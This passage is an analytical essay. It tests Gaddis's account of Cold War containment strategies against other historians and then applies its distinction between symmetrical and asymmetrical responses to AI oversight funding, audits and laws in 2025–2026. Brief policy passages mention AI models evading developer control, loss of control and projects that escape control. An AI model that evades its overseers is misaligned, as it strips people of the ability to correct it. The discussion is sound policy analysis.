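The averages fit Gaddis's account poorly, but they do not refute it. A government can believe that its means are growing and still spend a smaller share of them on defence. Kennedy's economists thought a tax cut would speed up growth, and Congress passed one in 1964. Between fiscal 1961 and 1965 annual output grew by about $156 billion, so Kennedy and Johnson could pay for more army divisions while defence took a smaller share of the economy. The Army grew from about 870,000 soldiers in 1960 to about 970,000 in 1964. Nitze and Keyserling had also hoped to pay for rearmament out of growth.

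This defence makes Gaddis's explanation harder to test, though. If officials could believe that means were expandable even as military spending fell as a share of output, historians have to look for that belief in what officials wrote and in the forces they bought.

The evidence is mixed. Gavin's *The Myth of Flexible Response* (2001) challenged the usual account of American strategy in Europe in the 1960s. A reviewer of his later book, in ISSF's *Roundtable XV 1*, reports that Gavin found the shift from massive retaliation to flexible response "almost entirely rhetorical". In this account, presidents treated nuclear doctrine as secondary, and it had little to do with what they did. Kennedy considered bringing troops home from Europe because keeping them there was draining American gold reserves.

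Gavin's argument is strongest for nuclear weapons and for Europe. It fits Vietnam much less well, because Kennedy and Johnson used the special forces and extra divisions there that flexible response had called for. Eisenhower had refused to send troops to Vietnam in 1954. No one can know whether he would have sent them in 1965, but he would have had a smaller army available.

Officials in both symmetrical and asymmetrical administrations also assumed that a failure anywhere would have repercussions everywhere. Gaddis's contrast can obscure this. According to the Joint History Office's (2011) official history of the Joint Chiefs under Kennedy, crises from Cuba and Berlin to the Congo and Laos led American policymakers to think this way. Nitze's committee had written nearly the same thing in 1950. Dulles, who served in an administration that Gaddis classes as asymmetrical, had made the same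 kind of argument over the islands of Jinmen and Mazu.

The National Interest's *Kennan's Containment Strategy* goes further, arguing that containment gave American governments relatively little guidance during the Cold War and looked prescient mainly afterward. That seems too strong, because the decisions Eisenhower's council made in October 1953 shaped American forces for years.

### Continuity, weak government, party and overreach

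The historian Melvyn Leffler thought the aims of American policy had changed very little. In *A Preponderance of Power* (1992), a history of Truman's foreign policy, he argued that from the end of the Second World War officials wanted the United States to be much stronger than any possible rival. They were determined to keep the industry and raw materials of Europe and Asia out of Soviet hands, and they worried more about hunger and political collapse there than about a Soviet invasion. On this view, NSC-68 was a call for more means to serve an existing purpose, as Nitze always said. Eisenhower's decision to keep Truman's commitments is also consistent with this view.

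Leffler's account, unlike Gaddis's, explains why commitments hardly ever shrank. But a constant aim cannot explain why spending tripled after 1950 and not after 1948. Leffler also drew most of his evidence from the Truman years, so his book is weaker support for continuity under Kennedy or Nixon.

The political scientist Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), which Gaddis discusses in the Hoover Institution essay, argues that Americans' traditional fear of big government limited how far any president could expand means by mobilising the economy. Congress, for example, never put Truman's plan for universal military training into effect. Governments had to rely on private companies to develop and make weapons. Gaddis came to think this helped win the Cold War, because companies and officials together produced better technology than Soviet planners could.

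Tax receipts fit Friedberg's argument well. The Economic Report of the President shows federal receipts between 15.7 and 19.1 percent of output in every year from 1952 to 1989, whether administrations believed means could expand or saw them as limited. Rising domestic spending then took up much of the room under that ceiling. According to the U.S. Government Printing Office, payments for individuals, such as pensions and medical care, grew from 4.7 percent of output in 1960 to 10.2 percent in 1980, while defence fell from 9.3 to 4.9 percent. In fiscal 1971 these payments exceeded defence spending for the first time in a series that starts in 1940. Friedberg's account best explains the ceiling, but it does not explain why Truman got so close to it in 1953 or why Reagan borrowed.

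Others looked to domestic interests. In *Building the Cold War Consensus* (1998), the political scientist Benjamin Fordham studied the politics of rearmament from 1949 to 1951, including Senate votes. He found that senators' support for rearmament followed their party and their states' economic interests, and that Truman gave up much of his domestic programme to get it. The second finding fits the fall in non-defence spending during the Korean War.

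Party also predicts the kind of response almost as well as beliefs about means do. Democrats were in office for both symmetrical strategies, and Republicans for the New Look, most of détente and Reagan's build-up. Party explains Reagan's build-up, which beliefs about means do not. But it doesn't explain Kennan's strategy, which a Democrat carried out, or Carter's, which mostly continued détente. The two explanations are hard to separate because Democrats were more likely than Republicans to believe that government spending could make the economy grow.

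Stephen Sestanovich, a former diplomat, described cycles of ambition and retreat in *Maximalist* (2014). Ambitious presidents such as Truman, Kennedy, Johnson and Reagan expanded American efforts, sometimes until they overreached. Eisenhower and Nixon, who each took office during an unpopular war, cut back until critics complained that they were letting the country fall behind. The fall in spending after Korea and Vietnam fits this account closely. The account also resolves the difficulty over Reagan, because an ambitious president in this cycle need not fight where his adversary chooses. Its weakness is that overreach is much easier to recognise afterwards. If the Korean War had ended with victory in November 1950, few people would have called crossing the 38th parallel overreach.

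### Objections to the question itself

All of these writers ask how the United States pursued containment. Some of Gaddis's early critics thought he should have asked whether it should have pursued containment at all. In *Foreign Policy*, a 1983 review in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, Bill Evers complained that Gaddis saw everything from inside the government and took its interventionist policy to be basically correct. Gaddis therefore gave little attention to opponents such as Senator Robert Taft and former president Herbert Hoover.

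This criticism is serious because Taft and Hoover were the most prominent Americans who wanted to trim commitments. Taft voted against the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949. Hoover proposed in December 1950 that the United States concentrate on the Western Hemisphere and a few island allies, and defend them mainly with its navy and air force. In Gaddis's scheme they are grouped with Eisenhower as believers in limited means, although he kept the alliance that Taft had opposed. Including them does not make their policy right. They would still have had to answer the argument in NSC-68 that the Soviet Union might acquire whatever the United States gave up in Europe.

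Evers also thought Gaddis had shown that economists were responsible for the military build-up of the early 1950s. He called it Keynesian deficit spending, after the economist Keynes, who recommended government borrowing in a slump. Nitze did consult Keyserling, but Truman paid for rearmament almost entirely through higher taxes.

Revisionist historians, who emphasised American economic interests, raised a further objection. Evers, though no socialist, agreed with them that Gaddis had left out a motive for defending Indochina. American officials thought Japan needed markets in Southeast Asia and might otherwise turn to China, as Eisenhower said publicly in April 1954. The omission matters less if one thinks, as Kennan did, that keeping Japan's industry out of Communist hands was itself a security interest. But Gaddis's explanation of why an area of little military value became worth a war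 is still incomplete.

### Reagan's combination

Reagan believed the country could afford much larger forces, so under Gaddis's pattern he should have used them to match the Soviet Union wherever it pressed. In the Hoover Institution essay, Gaddis lists ways Reagan instead tried to choose where and how to compete. Reagan replaced arms talks that had mainly capped nuclear arsenals with talks about reducing them. He announced a Strategic Defense Initiative to develop missile defences, which would have moved the competition into advanced technology, where the Soviet Union was weakest. He planned a navy of 600 ships, invaded Grenada, and criticised the Soviet government over human rights.

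Reagan also armed guerrillas fighting Soviet-backed governments, a policy that became known as the Reagan Doctrine. This reversed the American position in the Vietnam War, when the United States had fought Soviet-backed guerrillas. The United States spent roughly $3 billion on the war in Afghanistan over the 1980s, while the Soviet Union kept about 100,000 troops there and lost some 15,000 soldiers. Carter had begun the aid to the Afghan guerrillas, so part of Reagan's approach predated his presidency.

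The increase in means was real but depended on borrowing. Congress cut taxes in the early 1980s while defence spending was rising, and cuts elsewhere did not make up the difference. FRASER describes the deficits that followed as unprecedented in peacetime. The public debt, excluding debt held by government accounts, rose from 25 percent of output in 1981 to 39 percent in 1989. The country had been willing to pay higher taxes during a war under Truman, and under Reagan it was willing to accept a peacetime build-up when it did not have to pay for it at once.

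Anzalone (1993), in *The Cold War*, a student paper for the Air War College, concludes that Reagan's strategy was the first offensive one with sufficient resources. Reagan did have more to spend in real terms than most of his predecessors. But even at its peak under him, defence took a smaller share of output than in any year from 1951 to 1972, including all of Eisenhower's presidency. If Reagan's strategy was better resourced for its aims, that was probably due in large part to a larger economy and a more careful choice of contests.

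Gaddis thinks Reagan came closer than any other president to Kennan's original goal, which was for Soviet leaders to change their behaviour so much that containment was no longer needed. He thinks this was probably partly because Reagan combined expandable means with asymmetrical response, and partly because events inside the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe were already leading to that outcome.

Events inside the Soviet Union may deserve more weight. American intelligence estimated that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year since the mid-1970s, and found no great acceleration in response to Reagan's build-up. The Soviet economy was already growing slowly under an enormous military burden when he took office. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, might have tried to reform it whoever was the American president. Reagan's willingness to negotiate with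 him still mattered, but it had little to do with the military budget.

### How Gaddis revised his account

Gaddis conceded rather little about Reagan, answering that he had only been describing certain administrations, but he conceded more about continuity. He now thought Democrats and Republicans had always agreed on the purpose of containment, which was to get the Soviet Union to change its view of the world without appeasement or war. He called this shared purpose a kind of ballast. In his view, even Reagan wanted to change the Soviet Union, not destroy it, and President George H. W. Bush seemed to regret its collapse in 1991.

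He also thought he had neglected how consistently the United States worked through allies and international institutions. American power provoked surprisingly little resistance, partly because other governments found the Soviet alternative so unattractive and partly because they shared in the benefits of the American system. Leffler had also found continuity, but in the pursuit of superior strength. The two views are largely compatible, because a country can want to be far stronger than its rivals and still run its alliances in a way that suits its allies.

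Gaddis extended the book to the end of the Cold War in 2005, but the revised edition does not settle the argument over Reagan. Strategic Studies Quarterly notes that it covers Carter and Reagan in much less depth than the earlier chapters cover their subjects, since the government had not yet released many of the records. Historians now have more of them, so later research could change the account of Reagan, the case that fits Gaddis's pattern worst.

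### How much six cases can prove

Some of the alternation follows from the way Gaddis counted. He used only two types of containment and grouped consecutive presidents whose strategies were alike, Kennedy with Johnson and Nixon with Ford and Carter. The resulting periods have to alternate between the two types, whether economic belief, party or the last war caused the changes.

The connection between beliefs about means and the choice of response is a more substantial claim. It held for five of the six strategies and failed for Reagan's. If the two were unrelated and a match were as likely as a mismatch, at least five of the six would still match about 11 percent of the time (7 in 64).

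Even that calculation overstates the evidence. Planners who think their means are fixed cannot plan to match every challenge, so Kennan's strategy, the New Look and détente would have fitted the pattern under almost any theory. Only the other three strategies, whose planners thought means could grow, test it. NSC-68 and flexible response called for matching the adversary, and Reagan's strategy did not. Three cases are far too few to show what such a belief usually leads governments to do.

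The effect of the belief is also hard to separate from everything else that changed. New strategies arrived in 1953, 1961, 1969 and 1981 with a new party in the White House, and in 1953 and 1969 the new president also inherited an unpopular war. The strategy changed under the same president only in 1950, and that change took hold after North Korea invaded the South.

Reagan is an exception, which is enough to disprove the rule that presidents who believe means can expand always match their adversaries. Records of particular meetings are better evidence than a count of presidents for the weaker claim that the belief influenced decisions. Historians can trace Eisenhower's belief in limits from the National Security Council debates of October 1953 to the policy he approved. They would need equally good records to do the same for Kennedy and Reagan.

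## Funding AI oversight or narrowing it: choices made in 2025 and 2026

*AI oversight* is the testing, auditing, inspection and enforcement by which public bodies or their agents check AI developers. Few public records about it are yet as full as those of Eisenhower's council. Legislators and officials have published laws, budgets and press statements that give their decisions and the public reasons for them, but readers usually have to infer whether a shortage of means influenced those decisions.

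### What oversight promises and what it needs

A public body that commits to AI oversight undertakes to enforce certain duties for certain risks and systems. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, sets out all three precisely. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires that the model do one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control. The Act applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must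 publish a safety framework and follow it.

Legislators can narrow a promise like this by changing any one of its numbers. If they raised the revenue line to $5 billion, the Act's text would be almost the same, but it would cover fewer companies.

The means are money, skilled staff, computing power, access to models and legal powers, and a testing body needs most of them at once. Well-funded testers can do little if a developer will not let them see the model, and they also need to know how to test it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, makes this last point in HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregator's rewrite of another outlet's story. Older tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, checked only the final result, such as whether the agent had booked a flight, and missed mistakes made along the way.

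Legal power is probably the weakest of these means in the United States. President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order includes an explicit statement that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

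AI companies also make promises that resemble commitments, but no government has agreed to enforce most of them, and a company can withdraw one without a legislative vote.

### Money for government testing

The U.S. office that tests advanced AI models is a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. U.S. House members (2026) wrote to appropriators that Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026, including $10 million for the centre. The $10 million was a ceiling. As Federal Budget IQ quotes the wording, Congress required "no less than" $55 million for all of NIST's AI work but allowed "up to" $10 million for the centre.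 The centre's British counterpart has put its own funding at about £66 million a year.

Some members of Congress want to spend much more. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law and authorise money for it. In late November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans hoped to pass a bill before Democrats took over the House on 3 January 2027. That bill, which Obernolte co-wrote, would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times the present sum, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Vedomosti's headline describes the bill as an attempt to lock in weak regulation. A bill can do that and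 still increase funding, since a government can pay for many more testers without giving them the right to demand a model.

Money may not be the centre's most urgent need either. According to HeadTopics, the Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre then stopped publishing research. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report from the news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would make that move. An official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made it necessary. The move may bring testing closer to decision-makers, but an office in this condition would need time to turn $100 million into tests, much as the armed services in 1950 needed more than a vote in Congress to produce divisions.

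On 10 November 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would legally require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing their models. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews.

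According to MeriTalk, the bill also lets a developer release its model if the agency misses its review deadline. Any shortage of reviewers would therefore put unreviewed models on the market and leave the public with the risk. If models instead had to wait until their reviews were finished, the delays would hurt developers and give them a reason to lobby for more reviewers. American drug companies agreed to pay fees to their regulator in 1992 for a similar reason, since slow reviews were delaying their products. But under such a rule, an underfunded agency could hold up useful systems for months.

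### Audits that developers pay for

A government can also expand the means for AI oversight without raising taxes by making the companies pay. Illinois did this in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first American state to require independent safety audits of developers of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. From 2027, large developers must also share the state agency's administrative costs, so the agency need not compete with schools or roads for funding.

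The Act has several safeguards against a lenient auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in part. But the developer chooses the auditor, and may forbid it to take notes or copies and require it to work on the developer's premises. The state automatically receives only a redacted copy of the report.

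The audit's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which mostly means writing a safety framework that covers the required subjects and then following it. The developer decides in that framework what counts as a dangerous capability, so an auditor could find perfect compliance with a careless framework. The audit would still be useful for catching a company that announced strict safeguards and then ignored them, since nobody outside the company could otherwise tell.

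California took a softer approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The law does not require any developer to hire one, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". In it, McNerney, who wrote the bill, says California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

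CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the first version of the bill would have rewarded developers for certification. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission that could charge fees to the verification organisations. The legislature dropped both provisions. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it, so developers have less reason to pay for one.

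The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells audits of companies' compliance with California's AI laws must register with the state and meet standards of independence. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that this bill also changed before it became law. The original version would have taken effect in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

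Under the two California laws, the Government Operations Agency must by January 2028 write the requirements for verification organisations, decide when to suspend them, and consult working groups of engineers and safety experts. SB 813 appropriates no money for this work. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, as much as the federal testing centre receives. Registration fees will cover some of the cost, but the state can spend them only if the legislature votes to release them. California may therefore have created a small gap between commitments and means while trying to close a larger one. Newsom said he signed the bills because the scale of the technology demands "sustained action from every level of government", in a statement carried by MLex's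 *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

The companies have also offered access as a means of oversight. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

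An evaluator who works in the building could see a model during training and while only the company's own staff are using it. An Illinois auditor visits once a year, and a government tester under the June order may get 30 days before a model goes to outside partners. Embedding is therefore probably the most valuable of the three kinds of access, but it has the least legal protection, since no law obliges either company to keep its evaluators, give them any particular document or publish what they find. The accord that both companies and four others signed at the White House on 29 September, which provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, is also voluntary. HeadTopics reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor such promises.

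The new Congress may make some of this compulsory. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she originally sponsored with Obernolte. The new version would add audits of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only state laws that are less strict, so Illinois could perhaps keep its audits. Such a bill would expand both the commitment and the means of meeting it, so it could become law without narrowing the gap between them.

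### Narrower promises

California began narrowing its plans for AI oversight in September 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to audit their safety practices yearly and keep the ability to shut a model down. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, describes mainly as requiring major companies to disclose their safety protocols. The California Governor's Office (2025) adds that companies and the public can report serious incidents to the state's emergency services, that the law protects whistleblowers, and that the attorney general can seek civil penalties. The table compares both bills with the Illinois Act.

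| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Outside audit | Yearly, from 2026 | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
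| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Explaining his veto, Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove equally dangerous, and that it might hold back innovation. These reasons had little to do with the state's capacity. The first is an argument for covering more systems, but SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold, drops the audit and the shutdown requirement, and lowers the fines. It fits his concern for innovation much better than his first reason.

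Britain narrowed the stated scope of its testing body in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said this would protect citizens from people who use AI against them, and help the economy grow by building confidence in the technology. He also said the institute's work would not change, which would mean the narrowing was slight. The institute continued to study the safety question of whether people could lose control of advanced systems.

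Anthropic's change was larger. In its 2023 safety policy, the company promised to pause training or release if its safeguards fell behind what a model could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, published by Semafor that month, reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of planned safeguards.

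The argument has some force, since a pause by one company stops only that company. But it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors and made the promise anyway. A pledge that holds only while the company loses no ground to competitors is much less useful to anyone who relied on it. State law would not have prevented the change, because part of Illinois's own commitment depends on promises that companies can weaken. Under SB 315, a developer that weakens its framework must publish the new text and its justification within 30 days, and the state then enforces the weaker version.

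None of the three gave a shortage of oversight money as the reason. Newsom and Kyle cited innovation or growth, and Anthropic cited its competitors. When the European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, officials likewise defended the delay mostly as relief for companies, although the technical standards were also late. Humphrey wanted to cut commitments because the Treasury could not pay for them. Governments have more often trimmed AI commitments to spare companies, and a larger oversight budget would not have addressed that concern.

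### Fines, lawsuits and the threat of sabotage

A regulator with few inspectors can nominally keep its commitments by threatening a heavy penalty, much as massive retaliation relied on the threat of nuclear punishment. But a country that seizes territory and suffers nuclear punishment loses more than it gained, whereas a developer that breaks a rule and pays the fine usually keeps what it saved. A fine therefore deters only if its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is greater than the saving.

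If ignoring its own safety framework saved a large developer $5 million a year, the developer would come out $2 million ahead even if it were caught every time, because the heaviest Illinois fine is $3 million. The attorney general could allege several violations at once, and a public lawsuit might hurt the company's reputation more than its finances. But the fines alone are too small to replace inspection.

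The European Union's fines are much larger. Its AI Act allows a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover for a company that provides general-purpose models, which would be $600 million for a developer with sales of $20 billion. Violating the Act to save the same $5 million would not be worth the risk if the chance of paying the full fine exceeded about 0.8 percent. If an office examined one developer in twenty and pursued half of the violations it found, the chance would be 2.5 percent.

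Very large fines can therefore help a small staff deter violations, provided developers believe that officials will impose them. Developers have little evidence of that so far. Illinois cannot impose penalties until its Act takes effect in January 2027, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. Small violations are a further problem, because a regulator is unlikely to demand hundreds of millions of dollars over a late report, and a developer could commit many such violations.

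Liability leaves enforcement to injured people and their lawyers instead of inspectors. It costs the oversight budget almost nothing because the courts already exist, and it gives developers a reason to take precautions that no legislator has thought of. But victims can sue only after the harm, and a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. A developer at the $500 million revenue threshold might well be unable to cover a catastrophe of $1 billion, the damage threshold in the Illinois Act.

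Legislators have been cautious about using liability in this way. Illinois's SB 315 gave nobody a private right to sue. As introduced in February, a separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The state would have given up some of the threat of liability, which costs it little, in return for documents that someone would have to check.

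The boldest proposal for substitution relies on rival governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the major powers could deter one another from racing for dominance in AI by threatening sabotage. If one state's project came close to giving it overwhelming power, or seemed likely to escape control, rival states would disrupt the project, at first covertly and as a last resort by attacking data centres. They called this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

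The proposal is a substitution much like the New Look's. An agreed halt to dangerous projects would require rival powers to admit inspectors, and the three authors doubted that a halt would hold without verification. The threat is supposed to stop such projects more cheaply. But a government would still have to know what its rival was building and judge correctly that the project had crossed a line, so the proposal reduces the need for inspection rights more than the need for information. AI also advances in many small steps, and no single step may seem to justify attacking another great power.

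### Who has compared AI policy with containment

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, borrowed the word "containment" most prominently. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) called for a response to the spread of AI like the one the West organised in the early Cold War, and credited Kennan with the idea of combining hard power with economic and cultural pressure. He argued that every basic technology, from the printing press to the car, has become cheaper and spread widely, and that even nuclear weapons are only a partial exception. Containment would mean slowing the spread of AI and limiting its harm through regulation, technical safety work, audits, licensing, treaties and changes in the culture of technology companies.

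Suleyman wrote that his proposal was "not containment in the geopolitical sense", and that he sought a balance between people and their tools, with no rival state to hold back. He kept from Kennan mainly the idea of acting in every field at once, although Kennan's advice in the late 1940s was to concentrate on a few industrial centres. Suleyman does not rank the risks or estimate what his programme would cost, so the essay would be hard to follow as a plan, much as the Truman Doctrine would have been hard to carry out literally.

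Later writers have compared AI policy with other parts of the Cold War. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang used nuclear deterrence. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, used arms control, and concluded from Soviet violations of past treaties that China would cheat on an AI agreement while the United States obeyed it. They add that inspectors could count missiles but cannot count the possible uses of a general-purpose model, which can draft both legal briefs and fraudulent emails. They want the United States to impose "asymmetric controls" that deny China advanced chips and the tools for making them. According to their own note, an AI model largely wrote the article's section on the current state of AI, so the facts in that section need checking elsewhere.

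Their use of "asymmetric" is close to Gaddis's, because they want the United States to compete where it is strongest. But they are writing about rivalry with China and say almost nothing about how a government should check its own AI developers. No earlier published work seems to have applied Gaddis's distinction between symmetrical and asymmetrical containment to AI oversight.

Gottheimer's proposal for the NSA to review every covered model before release is the closest to a symmetrical response. Developers would determine the workload, because each new model and each substantial change to an old one would require another review. If a team needs the full 30 days, it can finish about 12 reviews a year. Forty releases would require four teams, and if developers doubled their output, the NSA would have to double its staff or leave some models unreviewed. Illinois spreads the same burden by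 requiring each new developer to hire its own auditor.

An asymmetrical overseer would choose which risks to focus on. It might put its best people on the two or three risks where a failure would be worst, inspect without warning, and leave minor violations to the courts. Britain's institute moved some way in this direction in 2025, when the government told it to concentrate on security. A narrower focus like this could reflect a strategy or just a lack of resources, depending on what the body would do with a larger budget. Neither the British nor the American government has said what it would do.

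## Where the Cold War comparison fits AI oversight and where it fails

Gaddis would probably discourage an AI overseer from simply borrowing Eisenhower's policy or Nitze's. In the Hoover Institution essay, he allowed that the principles of grand strategy may transfer across times and places but warned against copying the strategies themselves: "Copying substitutes for thinking by ignoring context altogether." He was writing about American foreign policy after 1991, but two of his reasons also apply to AI. Containment dealt with a single source of danger, whereas later dangers were multiple and hard to identify. It also benefited from an adversary so brutal and incompetent that it lost whatever appeal it once had. AI overseers face risks as different as biological weapons and fraud, and the companies they check make products that people want.

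Each Cold War argument about means also depended on assumptions about labour, rivals, threats or time, and it applies to AI oversight only where those assumptions still hold.

### The debate over Cold War analogies

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their writers admit that AI, which is software with uses throughout the economy and is developed mainly by private companies, differs greatly from nuclear weapons, a single class of physical weapon that governments developed and guarded. Governments also do not agree about AI's dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and shows what would fail. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946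 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw an attempt to preserve American dominance. Some of the writers take this as a warning against AI agreements that would lock in one country's lead.

If similarities and differences are both instructive, as this defence holds, it is hard to say when a comparison has failed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives more specific reasons for using nuclear arms control as a model for military AI, including the long record of hostile superpowers agreeing on ways to check each other. It also argues that AI researchers already know the basic ideas of nuclear deterrence, but that reason has more to do with convenience than fit.

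In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for advanced AI. Two of them, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

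Other scholars object to the phrase "AI cold war". Yujia He and Richard Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, reviewed 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents. Those who accept the phrase point out that AI has both civilian and military uses and is harder to contain geographically than missiles. Critics reply that the phrase exaggerates Chinese capabilities, much as Americans in the 1950s feared a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that did not exist. They also think it helps technology companies resist regulation. Some of the critics' figures are out of date because they predate the Chinese company DeepSeek's success in early 2025, but the argument about technology companies does not depend on those figures.

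Historians at the Käte Hamburger Kolleg in Aachen take a position close to Gaddis's. They write in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that history offers lessons but no blueprints, and that states adopted the nuclear safeguards they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

Nearly all of this debate is about weapons and rival states. The part of Hatz's review that covers domestic safety rules draws mainly on the regulation of nuclear power, aviation and medicines, not on containment, so it does not settle whether the Cold War arguments about matching means to commitments apply to a government checking companies on its own territory.

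### Can the means of oversight grow?

In 1950, Nitze and Keyserling could point to idle workers and factories. The government could train an unemployed man as a soldier in months, and the armed forces more than doubled between 1950 and 1953. But the people who can test an advanced AI model already have jobs, many of them at the companies whose models an overseer would be testing. A sudden increase in oversight budgets might mostly raise their pay.

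The three best-known public bodies are short of different things.

| | American testing centre | Britain's AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year | About £66 million a year | €46.5 million at the start |
| Staff | No permanent director | About 250, some 90 of them technical (August 2025) | 71 in the two main units for advanced models (August 2026) |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, and uncertain in September 2026 | Can demand information |
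| Power to fine | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |

Europe's problem is hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes rigid pay scales, recruitment that takes months, and a rule that staff must be European citizens. Recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, while technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn seven figures. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the office's compliance and safety units needed at least 200 staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units had 71 in August 2026 and expected about 40 more posts in 2027, for a total of about 111, just over half of Voss's minimum.

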